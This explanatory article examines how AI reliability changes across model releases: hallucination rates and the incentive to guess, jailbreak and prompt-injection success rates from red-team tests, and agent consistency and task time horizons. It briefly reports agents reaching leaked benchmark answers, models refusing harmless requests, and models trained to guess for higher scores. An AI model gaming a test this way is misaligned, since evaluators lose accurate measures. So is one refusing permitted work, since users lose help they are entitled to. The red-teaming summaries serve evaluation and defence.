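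Google's models went from guessing often to abstaining often in about a year. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and said Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high, which puts it at about 80% or higher. The rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The change of test probably doesn't explain the last drop. Claude Fable 5.1's rate differed by only about four points between the two versions, while a forecast of no change for Gemini 4 Carbon would have been 39 points too high. A forecaster looking only at accuracy would have seen modest progress, from 56% of the v1 questions answered correctly by Gemini 3 Pro to about 59% of the v1.1 questions by Gemini 4 Carbon.

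The other Gemini 4 version in the results, Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't be above 46. Its accuracy is therefore below 50% by the identity, at least ten points lower than Carbon's estimated accuracy, and its error share is between about 2% and 4%. A user who needs an answer would probably prefer Carbon, while one who would act on answers without checking them might prefer Argon.

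Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. In November 2025 they had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Jackson and colleagues attributed the company's lead to these low rates. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more often when it didn't know the answer. Both had net scores of about 43 on v1. Claude answered 67% of the questions correctly and 24% incorrectly, while GPT answered 63% correctly and 19% incorrectly.

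Another hindcast treats Claude 4.1 Opus, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 as three successive generations. The error share fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 20% for Opus 4.7, so the forecast for Fable 5.1 is 12% if the ratio stays constant. The actual share was 24%, about twice as high and closer to the no-change forecast of 20%. The example is imperfect because Anthropic released other models in between, and because another Claude model answers some of the questions as a fallback in the Fable results. Still, the trend forecast was as far off as for GPT-6 Astra, and its error was in the more dangerous direction because it predicted too few wrong answers.

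### Why guessing is harder to forecast than knowledge

In OpenAI's series, accuracy rose in four of the five steps between releases and never fell by more than three points. The hallucination rate fell by 30 points, rose by 29, rose by another 11 over the next two releases, and then fell by 41.

Accuracy depends on how much a model learned during training, which tends to grow with model size and the amount of training text. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were generally more accurate, but not always more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of the larger Chinese model Kimi K2, because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

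Most of developers' influence on a model's tendency to guess comes in the later stages of training, when they reward some answers and not others. They can change this tendency without making the model larger, and the next team can reverse the change just as quickly. On the truthfulness tests, too, training reversed a trend that had seemed to follow from model size.

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech examined both stages in the September 2025 paper on which OpenAI based its article *Why language models hallucinate*. They started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If it produced only true statements, one could also use it to recognise them by checking whether it gives a statement a high or low probability. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. More precisely, the base model's error rate is at least about twice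 the rate at which it would misclassify statements from an even mix of true and false ones.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this leads to a simple lower bound:

error rate ≥ *s*/*N* − small corrections

*N* is the number of statements about such facts in the training text, and *s* is the number of those statements that give a fact found nowhere else in the text. If the text contains 10,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

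Facts the model has seen only once matter, even though it could have memorised them, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be entirely new. This result goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once has probably missed many others.

One of the corrections is for calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. The bound is strong only if the base model is well calibrated, and training on text prediction tends to produce good calibration.

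Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess.

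"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that tests should state a confidence threshold *t*, give one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

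The ranking of OpenAI's two small models on SimpleQA depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. The older model, o4-mini, attempted 99% of the questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. It leads by two points if only accuracy counts, but if a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores −51 and the newer model −4.

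Live in the Future reports that a paper in *Nature* made the same argument about accuracy-only benchmarks two days before the launch of GPT-5.5. The argument explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but not when that will change. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its overall index in January 2026, so guessing began to lower models' scores in a widely watched ranking. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later that year with hallucination rates of about 90%, before the rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who relied on the new incentive would have correctly predicted the fall but expected it two releases too early.

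### What the lower bound does not forbid

The lower bound on the hallucination rate applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that it applies to all language models. A program that contains a fixed list of questions and answers and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It doesn't contradict the bound because it would not be a well-calibrated predictor of text. The same is true of a chatbot trained to abstain.

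For a chatbot that answers from memory, the bound works more like a ceiling on accuracy. By abstaining, the model can avoid giving a wrong answer, but it can't supply a fact it never learned. Its error share can still keep falling, as Gemini 4 Argon's 4% or less shows.

The bound also doesn't help much with estimating the next generation's accuracy, because outsiders don't know how often each fact appears in the training text. Adding more text doesn't necessarily lower the bound, since it repeats some rare facts and introduces others that appear only once.

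### Web search and longer answers

AA-Omniscience measures what models remember, but many people use models with web search. If a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates could look up the correct answer to 80% of the questions it would otherwise miss, its error share would fall from 37% to about 7.5%, even if it guessed as readily as before. A forecast based on the test without search would be far too pessimistic for a model with search. That forecast would need a separate series measured with search on, because the search tool can change at a different pace from the model.

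Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that can search still has a reason to guess when the search turns up nothing, if it was trained with scoring that rewards only accuracy. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search for the right thing. In their example, a model might look up the abbreviation MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol".

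Longer answers create another gap between the test and everyday use. In a newsletter on GPT-5.5's system card, Zieminski reports that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained a mistake only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. If a model makes ten claims per answer and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, about 33.5% of its answers contain a mistake. If its successor gets only 3% of its claims wrong but makes 13 per answer, about 32.7% of its answers contain a mistake.

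Each claim is now a quarter less likely to be wrong, but users find a mistake in almost as many answers as before. A short-answer test would not reveal this because each question covers only one fact. Forecasting the share of flawed answers also requires predicting how many claims the next model will make per answer. The developer can change that number in a single release, as it can the model's tendency to guess.

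## Resistance to jailbreaks across releases

Jailbreaks, unlike factual questions, change as models improve, because attackers look for a new one when an old one stops working. The attack success rate therefore depends on both models and attackers, and both are improving. On fixed sets of attacks, the rate has often fallen steeply from one release to the next, but experts who were free to invent new attacks still broke some of the best-defended systems within hours.

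### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarized two years of tests in which the Institute's experts attacked AI systems. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Some AI systems have become much harder to jailbreak. An expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that got one system to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting a system released six months later to answer such requests took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a newly developed jailbreak.

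Two data points fit both exponential and linear growth exactly. If the time an expert needs to jailbreak a system rose 40-fold every six months, the next system would take about 280 hours and the one after that 11,200, or more than five years of full-time work. If the time instead rose by the same number of hours with each system, the next two would take about 14 and 21 hours.

The ratio of 40 is also uncertain, because each time comes from a single evaluation. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment of the search. With one search per system, a measured ratio of 40 would be compatible with a true ratio from 1 to about 1,600, at 95% confidence. Real searches are probably less random than this, but measuring how much less would require repeated searches by different experts.

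The Institute did not name the two systems, so they could come from different developers and may not form a series. It also warned that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and topics one measures. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's tests, Davies (2025) compared topics on a single model. Jailbreaking it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference without any new release. Models with openly available weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

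### The record in 2026

Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. Extending the 40-fold trend would have given a forecast of at least 280 hours by then. The comparison is loose, because the earlier times were for biological misuse, which developers tend to defend against better.

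The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched in July, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Attackers' tools had also improved. In February, the Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

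Later in July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured jailbreaking effort in dollars. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models on sale in the same month, so an industry average would be a poor estimate of any one model's resistance.

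The Institute's experts had jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI's experts did not succeed. OpenAI's fixes may explain this, or the two groups may have had different skills, time and access.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations looked for jailbreaks before the model's September release and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, and it added protections against them. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. A search that finds nothing gives only a lower limit on the effort required to find a jailbreak, so the four organisations' result can't extend the series that began with 10 minutes and 7 hours.

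People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic denied that a researcher had bypassed its safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Until testers share such a scale, they may disagree about whether the same attack succeeded.

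### Prompt injection on a test that stayed the same

A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working, such as a web page. OpenAI ran two tests of known prompt injections on several releases, one covering connectors, which link the model to outside services, and the other covering search and function calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that each model resisted, and the table shows the share that each model failed to resist.

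| Model | Successful attacks, connectors | Successful attacks, search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Extrapolation worked well here. For search and function calls, extending the log-odds of the first two rates gives 29.8% for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 30.3%. Extending the first three rates by two generations gives 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the actual rate was 9.0%. Assuming no change gives much worse forecasts of 43.2% and 30.3%. For connectors, assuming a constant ratio gives 0.24% for GPT-5.4, almost exactly the actual rate. OpenAI measured recent versions of the older models, so a forecaster at the time might have had slightly different figures.

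The same method gives about 5% for GPT-6 Astra on search and function calls. There is no published result to compare this with, because OpenAI dropped both tests as saturated.

In two other tests, attacks succeeded less often against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement differed. With OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. On 1,810 attacks from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a threefold drop. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers of the GPT-Red type, and this training may have helped more on the first test.

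The success rates are also calculated differently, since OpenAI's is an average per attempt and Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 45%. A forecast of the attack success rate therefore has to state the number of attempts.

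### A jump that no trend predicted

OpenAI has changed its jailbreak tests more often. Before GPT-5.4, it replaced its old benchmark with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on these as GPT-5.5, and Astra did better. With the GPT-6 models, OpenAI published results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which it also ran on two older models. It tested the models without the other safeguards in its products. The forecast in the table extends the change in log-odds from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by one generation.

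| Successful attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Forecast | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 97% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 79% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 41% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 39% | 8.5% |

The forecasts were too high by 30 to 95 percentage points, and a forecast of no change would have been about as far off. The sampling error was at most about five points, so the drop was real on this set of prompts.

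The set exaggerates the difference between the models, though. OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts to break its earlier models. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts and two equally robust models, each of which fails on 100 of them, with 30 failures in common. If the tester keeps only the 100 prompts that broke the older model, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 30. The newer model appears to fail less than a third as often because of how the tester chose the prompts.

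OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were expected for this reason. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra also did better against the adaptive attackers. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to attacks that Astra was not trained on.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

General ability might seem a useful predictor, since testers measure it for every major model. Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about it.

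The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models that score higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, are harder to attack. It used attacks from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. GPQA scores accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in the attacks' average success rate across models (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on the effort and resources a developer puts into them. It added that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its other defences don't keep up.

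In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. For each of 29 targets, they compared the highest success rate of any attacker with the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The R² between the two measures was 0.83 after they excluded four early Llama models from Meta, which were far more robust than their scores suggested.

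In these experiments, success depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target. If *a* and *t* are their MMLU-Pro scores, the typical relationship was:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of *a* − log-odds of *t*) − 0.79

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the attacker succeeds 31% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues assumed a score of 89.8% for a human attacker. The formula gives such an attacker an 11% success rate against a target that scores 95%, and about 5% against one that scores 97%. They therefore forecast that attackers of fixed ability, including human experts, will succeed less often as models improve.

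The same study found that more capable models are better attackers. If attackers' scores rise as fast in log-odds as targets' scores, the gap between them stays the same, and the formula predicts no change in the success rate. The forecast of a decline therefore doesn't apply to people who use the latest model to help them attack.

Differences between the attackers probably explain much of the disagreement. The strongest attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, well below the leading targets, so it was outmatched in the way the formula describes. The people in the competition could invent new approaches and learn from each other's successes. The Institute also used a selection of their attacks, and if that selection favoured attacks known to work, it would leave out many that a capable model might resist.

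The choice of models also affects R², which falls when the models in a sample are more alike, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Halving the spread in ability would reduce an R² of 0.83 to about 0.55. The spread would have to be only about a seventh as wide to reduce it to the Institute's 0.097, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

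The exclusions raise the R² by removing the models that fit worst. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta's safety training made these four models so robust, and note that the Llama 2 models also sometimes refused harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general pattern, which supports treating the four as exceptions. For a forecaster, however, they are examples of a developer's investment in safeguards, which the Institute considers decisive.

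Newer models are also usually more capable and better protected, so capability can correlate with robustness without causing it. OpenAI's 2026 results fit the Institute's view better. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper and less capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, let through 5.4% of the prompt injections aimed at search and function calls, compared with Sol's 9.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but resisted jailbreaks no better in most of the table's categories.

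### Why this differs from factual error

Unlike the faults left in a machine after repairs, jailbreaks come from people who look for new ways to cause a failure. A developer can block all known attacks and see the measured success rate fall for several releases, until someone discovers an approach that works on every one of those releases. Earlier measurements can't predict this, because they cover only the old attacks. The rule that *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* doesn't help either, since it holds only if future attempts resemble the test.

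Developers also add defences for particular topics and products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic explained in June that classifiers in the earlier Fable 5 detected cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 on such requests was therefore partly a test of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic changed the classifiers, the result could change without a new model generation.

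A developer's choice of where to invest can improve one measurement while leaving another almost unchanged. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on the safeguards around the model. The model's refusal rate on the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks rose only from 57% for GPT-5.5 to 59%, but OpenAI reported that the product's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. For Astra, OpenAI invested more in training the model itself, and the refusal rate rose to 91.5%. Someone who tracked only the model's refusals would have missed the improvement in safeguards in July and been surprised by the rise in refusals in September.

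Developers partly choose how often a model refuses requests, just as they partly choose how often it abstains on factual questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra answered only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. OpenAI likewise warns that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, may come from refusing too much in general. A model that refused everything would have a jailbreak success rate of zero, so a forecast of that rate needs to be paired with a forecast of the share of harmless requests the model will answer.

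### What can still be forecast

The prompt-injection series suggests that the success rate of a fixed set of attacks can be forecast for a generation or two, as long as the developer keeps training against similar attacks and the rate is not yet close to zero. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) could become another such series. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques, and also measures whether they answer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis launched the index on 1 December 2026, so there is no series to extend yet.

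A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked almost all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks came from attackers that kept adapting. Both models would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of the fixed attacks.

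Testers could separate changes in attacks from changes in models by collecting new attacks every year and running all the attacks, old and new, on both old and new models. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 30% | 5% |
| This year's attacks | 60% | 28% |

The new model is six times as robust as the old one against last year's attacks. But attackers using the methods available at the time succeeded 30% of the time last year and 28% this year, so users are hardly safer. With several years of such data, a forecaster could extrapolate defenders' and attackers' progress separately.

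Harmful output in ordinary use is easier to forecast, because most users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past GPT-5.5 conversations and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of violations as for GPT-5.5, with a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method needs a finished model, so it can't be used to forecast beyond the next release. It would also miss attacks that exploit weaknesses found only after release, because those requests aren't in the old conversations.

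## AI agents: consistency on repeated tasks and success on long ones

Even when nobody attacks it, an agent may complete a task today and fail it tomorrow, or make a mistake hours into a long job. Researchers study the first problem by repeating tasks and the second by comparing tasks of different lengths. Their results give a rough estimate of how long models take to gain each further nine of reliability, but the estimate depends on assumptions that the data only partly support.

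### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

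Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats and asked the model afterwards how confident it was. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness covers how well the agent copes with new wording, new formats and faulty tools. Predictability covers how well the agent can identify when it has probably failed. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety.

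The final version of the study corrects the score for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a success rate *p* of 0.8, and the formula (2*p* − 1)² gives it 0.36. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint used a different formula:

1 − (sample variance)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

For the same agent, the sample variance is 0.20 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, so the result is −0.25, which the researchers counted as zero. This happened whenever the five runs disagreed, so the old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

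Five runs still make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would score 0 with unlimited runs, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance alone often produces the same outcome in four or five runs.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page of GAIA results, succeeded only 12.9% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%.

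### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. From the slopes in the preprint, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark (GAIA) and one-seventh as fast on the customer service one (τ-bench). Kahn probably swapped the two ratios, since Rabanser and colleagues found larger reliability gains on τ-bench.

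The leaderboard has a similar gap between agents. Averaged over both benchmarks, ten more points of accuracy go with about 2.6 more points of reliability. On GAIA alone, the figure is 1.8 points. But accuracy and reliability are strongly correlated across the 15 agents, at about 0.92, so the more accurate agents were usually also more reliable.

The overall score can rise only slowly, partly because one of its three components is already close to its maximum.

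| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Most of the difference between these two agents comes from predictability. Among the measures of predictability, calibration improved the most over time. Discrimination, which is how well an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which results to check.

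Newer models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. Most agents already handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded a request. Outcome consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

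Some of these comparisons use very few tasks. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829. If just one of the 26 tasks went from three successes in five runs to five, outcome consistency would rise by 0.037, more than the whole gain. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 at a second reasoning setting, so the rise in accuracy may partly reflect settings too.

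An agent's measured consistency varies more between benchmarks than between successive releases. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent*, a page on that model. A forecast of agent consistency that doesn't name a benchmark could therefore be right for one and off by more than 0.2 for the other.

The preprint's GAIA results also aren't directly comparable with the later ones. While preparing the final version, the Princeton researchers found that agents could access the correct answers. A file with the answer was in a folder the agent could open, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers fixed these leaks, along with problems that had held agents back, such as a missing component that made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail. Together, these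 changes could have raised or lowered accuracy.

### A straight line or equal nines

In *New Paper*, a blog post about their preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't believe agents will reach 100% reliability in three years, even though a linear projection of their own trend line gives that result. One reason is that they expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to achieve as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

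According to Kahn, the two best models in the preprint scored 85% overall. If scores rose in a straight line from there to 100% in three years, they would gain five points a year. The table compares that line with a curve that also gains five points in the first year, but on which the distance to 100% shrinks by a third each year.

| Years from now | Straight line | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
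| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 95% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.6% |

On the second curve, the score reaches 99% after almost seven years and 99.9% after more than twelve. The two forecasts differ by only 1.7 points after two years, so it is hard to tell from early results which is more accurate.

Results from models tested since then are inconclusive. The best overall score is now 0.87, but part of the increase may come from the corrected formula, which can raise consistency scores but not lower them. On GAIA, Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate there than either curve.

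A more basic problem is that a forecast in nines needs a plain success rate. The overall score on this scale averages three very different quantities, so a score of 99% would not mean that the agent fails once in a hundred tasks.

### Will higher accuracy be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency matters for current agents because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in important ways. A user can give the tasks an agent fails to a person if they are always the same ones, but has to check everything if the failures are random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that enough accuracy would make consistency irrelevant, but only in the extreme case. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can report complete confidence without being wrong, but they say current agents are far from that point.

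In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. The most accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard succeeds 80% of the time, so its failure rate would have to fall 200-fold to reach three nines. GAIA is also too small to confirm three nines. Even if an agent passed all 825 runs (165 tasks, five times each), the 3/*n* rule would only support a claim that its success rate is at least about 99.6%.

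The objection is stronger when a person reviews the work. A programmer who reads every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate frequent mistakes, and coding assistants became popular long before they were reliable. How reliable a model must be for a task therefore depends on who or what catches its errors.

Even a small failure rate matters more when a model has to be right every time. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would get the other 97% right all five times. With independent errors, a model needs a single-try accuracy of 99.4% to have a 97% chance of being right five times in a row, which means cutting its error rate from 3% to 0.6%.

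### Success on longer tasks

METR's time horizons show how a model's success depends on the length of a task, measured by the time skilled people need to complete it. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The length of task a model can complete with 50% success, its 50% time horizon, can be much longer than its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. For o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon grew by 49% between the two models, but the 80% horizon grew by only 25%.

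tdko considered this strong evidence against one model of AI progress in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the horizon grows faster than exponentially. That curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Getting there from 25 minutes would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits*, a news aggregator page, quotes a faster estimate from February 2026, that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. The same group had estimated a doubling time about twice as long in November 2025. The page's headline is misleading because the length of the tasks doubled while the success rate stayed at 80%.

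### What each nine costs

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that connects horizons at different success rates. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that any failure is final. Success then declines with length in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample declines over time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

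success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. For 99% success, the factor is 0.0145, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

The model can also forecast how long agents will take to become reliable at a given task. The table starts with a task that an agent completes half the time and assumes the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

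| Target success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.1 | 29 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 9.4 | 44 |
| 99.99% | 0.000144 | 12.8 | 60 |

After the first nine of reliability, each further nine takes about 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or 16 months. When failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly 0.69*t*/*h*, so each doubling of the horizon halves it. Adding a nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. This is the constant-ratio rule again, and it agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' expectation that each nine will be as hard as the last.

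Even if each extra nine of reliability is equally hard to gain, progress doesn't have to be slow. By Ord's model, an agent that succeeds on 80% of a set of similar tasks needs 7.8 doublings to reach 99.9%, which takes about three years at 4.7 months per doubling. Five nines (99.999%) would take between five and six years. The three-year estimate is about as long as the linear projection that Rabanser and colleagues rejected, although that projection was for the overall reliability score to reach 100%.

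The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Each additional nine of reliability takes 16 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months, but 23 months at METR's original estimate of seven months. At the November 2025 cyber estimate of roughly nine months, it takes about 30 months. The 4.7-month figure comes from cybersecurity tasks alone, and agents may improve at a different rate on other kinds of work.

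Under the assumptions of Ord's model, completing a one-hour task five times in a row is exactly as hard as completing one five-hour task. Success rates also multiply when several systems work in a chain. Kahn describes a study by Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. Used one after another, the tools had a combined reliability of 74%, the product of their accuracies.

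### How well the model fits

Ord's model predicts 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 minutes for o3, based on their 50% horizons. METR's figures were 25 and 20 minutes, so both predictions were too high.

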